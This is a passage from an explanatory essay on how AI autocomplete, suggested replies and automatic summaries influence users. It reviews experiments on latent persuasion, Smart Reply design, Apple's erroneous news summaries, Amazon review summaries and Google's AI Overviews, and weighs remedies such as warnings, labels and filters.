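People may also infer their opinions from what they have written. According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people without firm views work out what they think partly by observing their own behaviour. Someone who has just written four sentences about the dangers of social media might conclude that they must be worried about it. In support of this, Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions, though people who already agreed with the model also accepted more of them. Some people shifted without accepting any suggestions, but this may still fit the theory, because suggestions seem to change what people type themselves, and they could have drawn conclusions from that.

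Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the belief. The theory predicts the biggest shifts among people who wrote something they disagreed with. The interviews show little sign of such discomfort, since people mostly took suggestions they found acceptable. One writer noticed drifting away from a neutral position and was "fine with it".

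The last candidate explanation is biased recall, which Williams-Ceci calls biased scanning. Suggestions bring one side's arguments to mind, and those arguments are the easiest to remember when people answer the survey question. This would explain why people's views shifted even when they accepted no suggestions, and it fits the findings about topics. It looks like the best of the four explanations, but it still needs a direct test. If it is right, the effect should fade as people recall other arguments, so repeating the survey a week later would be a simple way to check.

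Jakesch and colleagues also considered whether people deferred to the assistant as they might to a person. Even among people whose opinion it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

### Objections to the experiments

The most important limitation in applying these results to Gmail or Word is that the researchers told their assistants to take sides. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the model's full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. A product whose suggestions split 55 to 45 might have a much smaller effect, or no detectable one.

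Jakesch and colleagues say they chose a strong slant to find out what was possible. They add that the experiment could also understate the influence of weaker slants, because participants used the assistant only once, whereas millions of people regularly use real products that share the same model. That is a good reason to investigate, but it is not evidence of a larger effect, since regular users might learn to ignore the grey text. The interviews by Bhat and colleagues support both possibilities. Some writers came to trust the assistant within a single session, while three found it a constant intrusion.

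Some evidence suggests that AI writing suggestions can slant what people write even when nobody intended it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues in which AI suggestions made Indian participants' writing more uniform and presented their culture through a Western lens. The experiment concerned writing, so it does not establish whether such suggestions also change what people believe.

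GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are well behind the models now in use, but newer models can still persuade people. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3, and people moved towards whichever side the researchers had told a model to argue. Those models argued openly for a position, so this is only indirect evidence about autocomplete. But if fluent prose encourages people to accept suggestions, as the interviews indicate, better models could well have more influence.

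A study participant paid $1.50 to write about an assigned subject has less at stake than someone writing to a politician about a local hospital, and might defend their opinions less carefully. But someone answering their fortieth email of the day may care even less. Field data would settle this better than further argument about online study participants.

People who guess an experiment's purpose may give the answers they think the researchers want. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was for, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. The later experiments hid the key question among unrelated ones. In the second of these, the researchers also told some participants outright that the assistant was biased, and this did not reduce the shift in opinions. If participants had been trying to please the researchers or prove that they could not be fooled,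 this warning would probably have changed the result.

The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing, and the objection that this follow-up was too short has no good answer yet. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or grows with repeated use. Jakesch and colleagues describe the shift in their experiment as probably "transient, inconsequential" and no greater than the ordinary effect of advertising. They were explaining why the experiment had not harmed anyone, but the remark seems at odds with their warning that language models may influence opinions on an unknown scale. Both could be true if a brief effect recurs every time someone writes. A study that followed regular users for a few months could test this.

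### Results from other teams

Most of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators, so results from other groups are valuable. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional student described in a biography. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some participants wrote alone, some consulted a neutral assistant, and some consulted one with hidden instructions to follow gender stereotypes. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, then counted the sentences in each plan that described the student as independent or focused on achievement.

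With the biased assistant, the share of such sentences was 24 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 12 points among people who wrote alone. With the neutral assistant it was 3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Almost all of the biased assistant's effect came from essays about women, which described them as less independent and ambitious.

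This study supports the finding that a slanted assistant changes what people write, but it did not test whether their opinions change. The assistant was also a chat tool that participants had to prompt at least three times, and each version of the essay had only about 20 writers. People who wrote alone brought stereotypes of their own, which the neutral assistant may have reduced, so text written without AI is not automatically an unbiased standard.

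Hossain and colleagues also discuss a 2023 study in which Wambsganss and colleagues found no significant gender bias in German peer reviews that students had written with AI suggestions, or in the suggestions themselves. This is consistent with the other studies, because the assistant had no measurable slant to pass on. If anything, it is mildly reassuring about products whose makers have checked them for bias.

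A 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé found that predictive text favouring stereotypes made people's stories more stereotyped, but stereotypes persisted even when the suggestions went against them. Slanted suggestions may have more effect when they agree with what people already tend to write. If so, a company could not rely on an opposite slant to undo the first. The field most needs an independent team to repeat the measurement of people's opinions before and after they write with autocomplete.

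### Remedies

In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but the shift was no smaller in either group. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. The result is consistent with research on defaults, in which disclosing a nudge did not usually make it much weaker.

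A different warning might still work. Science News likens the one in this experiment to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. A general caution like this gives readers little to act on, because it does not identify which arguments they are seeing too often or which ones are missing.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a more specific message did reduce persuasion in a chat. ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic misconception. Some of them first read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%, and a milder one by 23%. A notice that mentioned bias without giving a direction had a significantly smaller effect than either.

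Naming the direction of a slant may therefore be worth testing in autocomplete, but the chat experiment suggests two difficulties. The strongest message led people to write more and argue back, and a writer cannot argue with an autocomplete suggestion. A warning that appeals to party loyalty can also make people resist good arguments. The same message made people resist a model that was presenting the consensus among economists, so more of them kept their misconceptions.

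Gao and colleagues tried showing people the assistant's own values. They put 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, to GPT-4o and displayed its answers as bar charts. Then 149 people from India and the United States wrote two short texts with autocomplete from the same model. On average, those who had seen the charts took 20% less of their text from the assistant.

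Only one of the three versions produced a statistically significant reduction in how much text people took from the assistant. People who saw the charts before doing anything else took 24% of their text from it, compared with 36% for people who saw no charts. Their writing was also more distinctive. Showing the assistant's values beside the person's own, which the researchers had expected to work best, had no significant effect. The analysis appears to count each person's two texts as independent observations, which would make the significant result look more certain than it is.

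A bigger problem with treating this as a solution to latent persuasion is that Gao and colleagues measured how much text people took from the assistant, not what they believed afterwards. In the *Science Advances* experiments, views shifted even among people who took nothing. The charts also didn't describe the actual suggestions, most of which were neutral on the values shown. The useful part may have been the reminder that the assistant could have values at all.

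The evidence is stronger for removing the slant from suggestions than for warning people about it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the neutral assistant left no detectable gap between essays about men and women, without requiring writers to be vigilant. But a company has to find a slant before it can remove it, and "neutral" is harder to define for the death penalty than for two biographies that differ only in a name.

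Bhat and colleagues suggest changing when and where suggestions appear. Software could show suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put any that might change the argument in a sidebar. It could also offer several alternatives, so that one polished sentence does not look like the default. These ideas follow sensibly from the interviews, but they need testing in the same kind of experiment in which the warnings failed.

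Naaman writes down his thoughts before he turns to AI for help, as a precaution, according to Science News. Autocomplete makes this difficult, because a suggestion can appear the first time the writer stops to think.

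## Suggested replies in email and messaging

Suggested replies affect the recipient as well as the user, and the recipient did not choose the feature and usually cannot tell whether the sender used it. The best-documented example is Smart Reply, which Google launched in its Inbox email app in November 2015.

### How Smart Reply chose three answers

The original Smart Reply picked from a prepared set of responses. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explain in *Smart Reply* that letting their model compose freely was risky because it had learned from real emails, in which people write things like "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". The engineers instead collected common short sentences from users' mail, sorted them by purpose, such as thanking someone or declining, and asked human raters to check the sorting.

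When an email arrived, Smart Reply used a small neural network to estimate whether the user was likely to answer it from a phone. It offered suggestions for only about 11% of messages, leaving out newsletters, sensitive topics and open-ended questions. For the messages that remained, a larger model searched for the prepared responses a person would be most likely to send.

The top responses tended to repeat one another. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten best were all ways of saying yes. The system therefore went down the list and skipped any response with the same purpose as one it had already picked. If the leading suggestions still included a yes but no refusal, it searched again among refusals only and put the best one in third place. The user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Likewise, the system added a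 positive option when all the suggestions were negative.

This is an early case of a company finding a slant in an ambient feature and correcting it. Kannan and colleagues thought the model favoured yes because people agree more often in email and word their refusals less directly. They added the refusal anyway, to give users "a real choice". If they had copied past behaviour, users could have accepted an invitation with one tap but would have had to type a sentence to decline it. The correction also suited Google, because people tapped suggestions about 7.5% less often when the engineers turned off the rules on variety. A company might be slower to correct a slant that increased use. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept the forced refusal.

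An early prototype had a stranger slant, which was to suggest "I love you" in answer to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the engineers had trained the model to produce likely replies, and "I love you" is very common in email, so it was a safe guess when the model was unsure. The engineers fixed this by adjusting each reply's score for how common the reply was in general. In simplified form:

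score = probability of the reply to this email / probability of the reply to any email

Suppose a reply's score is its share of the replies to a given message divided by its share of all replies. If "I love you" makes up 1% of replies to a meeting request and 1% of all replies, it scores 1. If "Sure, I'll be there" makes up 0.5% of replies to the request but only 0.05% of all replies, it scores 10 and is suggested instead. A preference for saying yes is much harder to notice than a declaration of love to a colleague, because each yes looks sensible.

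In 2016, Smart Reply helped with 10% of the replies people sent from Inbox on mobile devices. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) put the share at about 12%.

### Suggested replies in 2026

Newer products generate a reply for each message. Gmail's Suggested Replies can match the user's tone and add details from their other emails, such as flight times or hotel booking codes. According to Google, users can see which emails Gemini drew on but can't edit the list, and people with personal accounts get this personalisation only if they pay for an AI plan. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026) reports that Apple's Smart Reply now also draws on the user's writing style.

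Whether people see these suggestions without asking depends on the product and the country. Gmail's suggestions require the "smart features" setting, which Google leaves off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere, users who don't want Gmail's new AI tools have to switch them off, according to People Matters. Apple's suggestions appear whenever its AI system is active. The off switch is in the keyboard settings, according to heise online's *"Smart" replies in Apple Mail*. In Teams, Microsoft turns suggested replies on by default, and selecting one sends it immediately.

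Users come closer to consciously invoking WhatsApp's version. WhatsApp (2025) made its Writing Help tool optional and off by default. The tool can now draft a reply from the conversation, but the user has to tap an icon to get one, according to Global Dating Insights' *WhatsApp Expands AI Features with Smart Reply Drafting*.

Slants are harder to check for when a system writes replies than when it chooses them from existing sentences. Google could, in principle, inspect every response the 2016 system was able to offer, but a company can only test samples from a model that writes a new reply each time. Google's help page for Suggested Replies does not mention a rule guaranteeing a refusal among the suggestions, though such a rule would be just as useful now.

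### The ban on gendered pronouns

In January 2018, a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" into Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggested "Do you want to meet him?" *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee et al., 2019) reports that the same sentence about a nurse led to a suggestion with "her". Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'* carries Reuters interviews from November 2018 in which Google revealed that it had banned gendered pronouns from Smart Compose's suggestions. A team of about 15 engineers and designers had tried several workarounds, but none was free of bias. The ban affected fewer than 1% of suggestions, and Google also applied it to Smart Reply. LinkedIn said it avoided gendered pronouns in its suggested replies too. Google told Mashable that the ban was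 already in place when Smart Compose launched that May.

Google stopped its software from guessing people's gender in its suggestions, an early behaviour rule for an ambient feature. As with other slants, the problem was a pattern across many users, in which the software assumed that investors were men and nurses were women.

A ban works well for pronouns because there are only a few and writers can easily type their own. Listing every phrase that favours one side of an argument about the death penalty would be much harder. Even for gender, the ban was narrow. Global News noted that predictive keyboards from Google and Apple still completed "police" as "policeman".

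Filters can also bias suggestions. Google had banned slurs and expletives from its predictive tools, but also mentions of its business rivals. Users have reason to welcome the ban on slurs, but the ban on rivals mainly protects Google. If a company published its list of filters, outsiders could distinguish those that serve users from those that protect the company.

### Conversations with and without suggestions

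Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, tested how suggested replies affect both people in a conversation. They recruited 219 pairs through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each pair used a text chat to agree on three ways the website could better handle unfairly rejected work. The researchers randomly and independently assigned each person to see or not see suggestions from Google's reply software, so some pairs had two people with suggestions, some had one, and some had none.

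Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages on average. People who had them available sent 10.2% more messages per minute, but they didn't necessarily reach agreement sooner, because even a short reply like "Sounds good" counts as a message.

After the chat, participants rated their partners and guessed how often those partners had used suggested replies. They rated partners who used more suggested replies as more cooperative and friendlier, but gave lower ratings to partners they suspected of using them. Both results can hold because participants guessed poorly. The correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

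The evidence that people are judged more harshly when suspected of using suggested replies is weaker than the evidence that using them helps. Participants may have suspected a partner of tapping canned replies because they already found the partner curt. Hohenstein and colleagues adjusted for how much partners really used suggestions, but this doesn't settle whether the suspicion or the bad impression came first.

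### Separating the offer from the use

Hohenstein and colleagues could randomize who was offered suggestions, but not who used them. People who use many suggestions may be friendlier or more hurried than those who use few, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the feature with differences between the people. To avoid this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which changes how much people use a feature and affects the outcome only through that use. Their instrument was the random decision to offer suggestions to the partner.

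The method has three steps, shown here with invented numbers:

1. **Compare use.** Partners with suggestions available use them for 20% of their messages. Partners without them use them for 0%.
2. **Compare ratings.** On average, people rate partners who had suggestions available 2 points higher for cooperation. This average includes partners who ignored the suggestions, which keeps the comparison random.
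3. **Divide.** The effect of use is the difference in ratings divided by the difference in use, or 2 / 0.20 = 10 points. This is the estimated effect of going from no suggested replies to nothing else, so each extra 10% of messages adds 1 point.

In the real experiment, the estimate for cooperation was 15.7 points, or about 1.6 points for each extra 10% of messages. If the score is the sum of the seven survey answers, it runs from 7 to 49, so this effect is modest. The estimate is also imprecise, since the reported statistics imply a range of roughly 3 to 29 points.

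The method assumes that offering suggestions affects ratings only through their use. Hohenstein and colleagues had good grounds for this assumption, because participants did not know whether their partner had suggestions or which messages came from them. But if merely seeing a cheerful suggestion led the partner to type more warmly, the offer would improve the ratings even if the suggestion went unused, and the calculation would wrongly attribute the improvement to use. The method therefore can't show that exposure alone has no effect, because it assumes this.

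### Tone changed when people used the suggestions

A second experiment, with 291 new pairs, provides better evidence about exposure. Both people in a pair saw either Google's standard suggestions, positive suggestions such as "I like it", negative suggestions such as "No you are not", or no suggestions. Software then scored the tone of the messages from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive).

Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35) or Google's suggestions (d = 0.32). Conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none, although Google's suggestions had made messages slightly more positive in the first experiment. It is unclear how much more positive they make ordinary conversation.

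When Hohenstein and colleagues left out the messages people had sent by tapping a suggestion, the differences in tone almost disappeared. They concluded that the suggestions changed the tone because people used them, not because people saw them.

Leaving out tapped messages is reasonable, but it could hide a small exposure effect. Someone who taps "I like it" no longer needs to type something similar, so the remaining typed messages may be less cheerful than they would have been without suggestions. In the first experiment, leaving out tapped messages reduced the estimated effect of having suggestions only from 0.026 to 0.019. The smaller estimate was not statistically significant, but a small effect remains possible.

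In the first experiment, people also typed more positive messages themselves when their partner used more suggested replies, even though they could not tell which of the partner's messages were suggestions. So a feature can influence the writing of someone who has turned it off.

### Why exposure was enough for autocomplete

In the Cornell autocomplete experiments, people's opinions shifted even when they accepted no suggestions. Hohenstein and colleagues measured tone and impressions of the partner, and did not report whether anyone changed their mind about rejected work, so their finding on suggested replies does not necessarily conflict with this. A person might easily remember a suggestion's argument while ignoring its tone.

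The suggestions also differed in content. Jakesch and colleagues' assistant offered at least two sentences arguing one side of a debate, whereas "I like it" gives no reasons. If autocomplete changes opinions by bringing one side's arguments to mind, a three-word reply would do little to change them. Placement may also matter, since a row of buttons is easier to ignore than grey text at the cursor.

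In *Who Wrote this?*, Wenker (2023) argues that exposure to suggested replies primes people by bringing certain words or ideas to mind, which changes their answers, and that time pressure adds to this effect. He reports support from an experiment and interviews. However, he acknowledges that earlier research had not established whether biased suggestions lead to biased behaviour, and he cites evidence that writers often tone down suggestions that are too positive.

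The difference between a short pleasantry and an argument looks like the best explanation. If it is right, the 2023 finding may not apply to the drafts Gemini now writes. If a draft declines an invitation by saying the week is too busy, the user has read a reason to decline even if they reject the draft.

Longer drafts also change the user's role. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Fu and colleagues in which suggestions for whole emails turned people into editors. People who got these suggestions finished faster, but those who got sentence suggestions felt more in control and wrote more original content. A useful next experiment would offer people either short replies or full drafts that take the same position, then measure their tone and opinions.

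### Honesty towards the recipient

Wenker's claim that someone who receives a suggested reply is "effectively talking to an AI impersonating the user" is too strong for a reply like "Sounds good". The sender presumably read the message, agreed and chose the suggested words to say so, much as people sign printed birthday cards. If the sender means it, the recipient has correctly learned that the sender agrees.

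Recipients often infer more from a reply than its literal content. Someone who has just lost a parent and receives "I'm so sorry, I'm thinking of you" will probably assume that the sender took a moment to find those words. If the sender only tapped a button, the assumption is false, and the sender could have foreseen that the recipient would make it. A suggested "Yes, Tuesday works" is much less likely to mislead, because the recipient only wants to know whether Tuesday works. Whether an undisclosed suggestion deceives therefore depends mostly on how much the recipient cares about the sender's effort or feelings.

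Product design can make deception more likely. In Teams, tapping a suggested reply sends it immediately, so the sender has no chance to edit it. Imitating the sender's style removes clues that might have made the recipient suspect AI. WABetaInfo presents it as an advantage of WhatsApp's Writing Help that recipients never know that AI was used.

A label such as "written with AI" would be the obvious remedy, but it could count against the sender. Zindulka and colleagues describe research by Liu and colleagues in which people trusted the writers of emails less after learning that AI was involved. In the experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues, participants similarly gave lower ratings to people they suspected of using AI. If labels were voluntary, few people would have much reason to use them, since disclosure would lower trust in them while keeping quiet would let them save time and perhaps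 seem friendlier.

A compulsory label would remove the advantage of hiding AI use. It could also help people wrongly suspected of using AI, and the weak correlation between suspected and actual use implies that there are many of them. However, the label would apply equally to "Thanks!" and to a message of condolence. Most recipients would not care whether AI wrote "Thanks!", and the sender might lose some goodwill without any benefit to the recipient.

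Limiting what the feature suggests may work better for sensitive messages. Wenker reports that Smart Reply filters emotional statements, and that people are reluctant to let AI speak for them on intimate matters. As with the pronoun ban, users lose little, since they can still type the words themselves. The limit would be harder to enforce in a full draft, where any sentence can express feeling. A label might be worth its drawbacks for long drafts that the sender has barely edited.

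Recipients have little say in whether AI suggests what others write to them. OkCupid, a dating app, lets members turn off AI suggestions for opening messages, but warns that other members' phones may still use their public profile to suggest what to write to them.

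## Automatic summaries of reviews, news and search results

An automatic summary affects both its readers and the people whose words it condenses, such as reporters and product reviewers. Usually neither group asked for it. To write a summary, a language model has to choose which points to keep, how much space to give each, and how to reword them.

A model that summarizes reviews can go wrong in choosing what to include, how much space to give it, and how to word it. Suppose 80 of a camera's 100 reviews praise its pictures and 20 report a stuck shutter. The model could leave out the shutter, give it half the summary, or turn "the shutter stuck after a year" into "the camera does not work". Only the last is a false statement, but all three would mislead a buyer.

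Unlike a ranking, a summary contains claims that can be false. Readers often can't easily check them, because they see the summary first and sometimes read nothing else.

### False headlines on the iPhone

Apple launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the UK in December 2024. One feature combines several notifications from an app into a short summary. Within days, some BBC News readers saw a summary on their iPhones that included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC reported that the rest of the notification, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate, which probably made the false part easier to believe.

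The BBC complained to Apple that its audiences had to be able to trust anything "published in our name", including notifications. It also described a screenshot, which it could not verify, of a summary of New York Times alerts from November that included "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, not that he had been arrested.

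Apple did not respond to the complaint until January. By then it had also sent BBC Sport readers summaries falsely reporting that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, hours before it began, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Apple to update AI tools after BBC complaint over inaccurate news alerts*, Apple said the features were optional and still in beta, and promised an update to "further clarify" when text was a summary. This would have helped readers identify who was responsible for an error, but it would not have made the summaries more accurate.

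Later that month, after another error in a summary of a Washington Post story, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* quotes Apple's statement that the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable". The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted Apple to keep them off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. No newspaper could meet that standard either, so a fairer test would be whether the summaries are wrong more often than the headlines they replace.

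News summaries returned in iOS 26, first in a test version in July 2025 and then for all users. Miller, in *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, describes a set-up screen where users chose whether to turn them on. Those who did saw a bright red warning: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that the summaries appeared in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence". 9to5Mac also found a prompt among the notifications asking whether to keep summarising alerts from a given app.

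A month after the public release, 9to5Mac thought the summaries were performing better than before, though Apple had said little about what it had changed. News summaries still carried the red warning in August 2026, according to *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026). Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 has instructions for turning on notification summaries and then picking the apps to summarise.

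Asking users first was a real improvement because it made the feature more like one they consciously invoke. The warning is a weaker remedy, since notification summaries are meant to save people from opening the app, and checking a summary requires opening it. Apple also had an unusually easy alternative. A news alert is already a summary written by someone who has read the story, so the phone could show the original alert whenever the software's confidence in its own summary is low.

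### True sentences in the wrong proportions

Checking each summary for errors would not catch every problem. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), researchers had Apple's model summarise 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was White, 64% when Black, and more than 80% when Hispanic or Asian. All of those mentions could be accurate, because the bias is in which facts the model keeps. As with autocomplete, this bias shows only across many outputs.

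The audit also found that, in 900 social scenarios the researchers had left ambiguous, the model made up an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations followed stereotypes. Ordinary messages are seldom so ambiguous, so these figures probably overstate how often this happens on people's phones.

Summaries by different models can also give different impressions of the same material. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) scores how acceptable a policy proposal appears once the arguments for and against it are counted. On the proposal where the summaries differed most, the score was 0.89 in a summary by the model Haiku, which suggests consensus, and 0.54 in a summary by Sonnet, which suggests a balanced dispute. Someone who read only one of these summaries would have had no reason to suspect that another model's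 summary could give such a different impression.

In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) tested how two kinds of AI summary affected 144 people reading simulated online discussions. Prose summaries made polarised threads look balanced, and readers changed their opinions less. Percentages showing how many commenters agreed and disagreed pushed readers towards the majority more than the comments alone did.

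The prose summaries are harmful because they leave readers with a false belief about how people are divided. That readers change their opinions less is not a harm in itself. Percentages would correct the false belief but also increase conformity, and they would mislead readers who take the commenters to be a sample of the public. A summary that gives a percentage should at least state how many people it counts.

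Summarizing a discussion can also improve it. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social networks, in which summaries raised the quality of people's comments without a systematic increase in toxicity.

### Reversing Amazon's review summaries

Amazon shows a one-paragraph summary beginning "Customers say" alongside the reviews of many products. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment at the University of Illinois that compared the influence of these summaries with that of the reviews.

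The 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they went through three stages:

1. They saw the title, picture and description from the real Amazon page.
2. They saw either an AI summary or four customer reviews. The researchers assigned each person at random to one order for all four products.
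3. They saw whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After every stage, they rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, each on a five-point scale.

The researchers wrote each opposing summary by reversing the judgments in a real one, keeping its structure and the features it mentioned. For example, an autofocus that was "fast and better" than another camera's became slow and not better. Favourable reviews were those with four or five stars, and unfavourable reviews were those with one or two. Across the four products, each participant saw every combination of reviews and summaries, including summaries that contradicted the reviews.

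A source's influence was the change in a person's rating right after they saw it, counted as positive if the rating moved in the source's direction. For example, if a rating fell from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the influence was +2. On average, summaries moved attitudes by 0.64 points and willingness to buy by 0.61.

These averages conceal a large difference between negative and positive summaries. The published model implies the following shifts in attitude for someone whose previous rating was average:

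| AI summary | Seen before the reviews | Seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Positive | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

Part of this difference may come from the scale. People had just read the seller's description, so many probably began with a fairly good opinion. Someone who starts at 4 out of 5 can fall by three points but rise by only one, and the model does not correct for this. Still, research on ordinary reviews has also found that negative reviews have more effect than positive ones.

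The effect of the summaries depended heavily on whether people saw them first or second, while reviews moved people about as much in either position. When the two sources disagreed, reviews changed people's attitude ratings 77% of the time and summaries 54% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the first source they saw, adjusting too little from that starting point, and that only user reviews could displace an existing anchor.

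The evidence supports the second conclusion better than the first. The test of anchoring measured how much people's opinions changed at each stage rather than their final opinions. If the reviews had their full effect even when people read them second, the summary cannot have anchored opinions very strongly.

The reviews may have had such a strong effect partly because they were more vivid than most summaries could be. One camera review included a warning in capital letters not to buy the camera and described a photo shoot that the shutter had ruined. The experiment showed everyone the correction, but real shoppers can skip the reviews, and someone who has read a bad summary may move on to another product.

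### What people thought had influenced them

Wang and colleagues also asked people to rank the description, the summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. These rankings could reveal an awareness gap, the difference between how much a feature influenced people and how much they say it did. People ranked the summary above the reviews 15.6% of the time, but the summary was more influential in about 27% to 28% of cases. In about 28% of comparisons, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and in about 5% they made the opposite mistake.

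The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and how helpful people find a source may not show how much it influenced them. Suppose someone reads a negative summary, lowers their rating by two points, and then reads four reviews that confirm the summary. Their rating doesn't change again, so the measured influence of the reviews is zero. Yet the person could reasonably call the reviews more helpful, because they made a doubtful claim credible. This probably explains some of the gap. A better study would ask people directly how much each source had changed their mind.

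If the rest of the gap is real, warnings about the reliability of AI would not address the problem, because these participants were already sceptical ("I listen to people over AI", one wrote) and the summaries still shifted their ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest showing people afterwards which source had actually shifted their ratings, which would at least give them information they lacked.

### Summaries above search results

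The stakes are higher in search, where a single company's summaries can cover almost any subject. These summaries also seem to keep many people from reading further. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing data in which about 18% of Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an Overview. When there was an Overview, they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the Overview in 1%.

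Google chooses which searches get an Overview, so these figures do not prove that Overviews halve clicking. It may choose simple questions that people would have settled from the results page anyway. People also sometimes leave without clicking because they already have what they need, which search engineers call "good abandonment". *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that reduced a click-based measure even though predicted good abandonment improved. But a reader who is satisfied with a wrong answer leaves in the same way as one who is satisfied with a right answer.

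So accuracy matters a good deal. When Google's AI Overviews launched in May 2024, some users read that they should put non-toxic glue on pizza and that geologists recommend eating a rock a day. Google called these "isolated examples", according to the BBC. Readers are most likely to reject advice this absurd, but *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports weaknesses that are harder to notice. It found that AI search cited significantly fewer highly credible sources than traditional search, and significantly more sources of low credibility. It also describes two randomised experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people needed for a task. People's answers were about as accurate as with ordinary search, but only when the model was right.

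Citations are a poor safeguard if hardly anyone follows them. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a large experiment in which adding links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, provide the best evidence on how summaries affect opinions. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results with instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

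People who saw a summary about benefits had a more favourable attitude than people who saw no summary (d = 0.25), and those who saw one about harms had a less favourable attitude (d = 0.27). These effects are small, but slightly larger than the shifts in opinion in the 2023 autocomplete experiment. Only the summaries about harms clearly affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

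The control group had all the same information, so the summaries must have changed people's attitudes by selecting and emphasising some of it. This is the strongest evidence that a summary can mislead while staying faithful to its sources. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Dolan (2026) similarly reports that even factually accurate chatbot summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions.

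Moving the summary from the top of the page to the middle only slightly weakened its effect on attitudes, and made no significant difference to intentions or policy views. Placement mattered much more in the Illinois experiment. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues hid the second source until people had rated the product, whereas people using a search page can look at a coloured box wherever it is. Xu and colleagues' participants could not click on anything, had not chosen the question, and gave their opinions immediately, so the size of the effect in real searches is uncertain.

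In a more encouraging field experiment in October and November 2024, The Washington Post randomly gave some of the 37,561 readers who used its search an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) reports that the answers diversified readers' collective attention and increased their consumption of shared information. But every source was a Post article that an editor had already approved, a protection that a search engine summarising the whole web lacks.

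### What honesty requires of an unrequested summary

Automatic summaries should meet a stricter standard of fidelity than chatbot answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question may prefer a doubtful answer to none, but readers didn't ask for the summary, and if the company leaves it out when the model is unsure, they still have the headline, the reviews or the links. Every claim in a summary should follow from the source, including details such as whether an arrest has happened or a court has only asked for one. Companies can test this by having people compare a sample of summaries with the originals, claim by claim. They should publish the error rate, because readers can't tell from a general warning how often summaries change the meaning.

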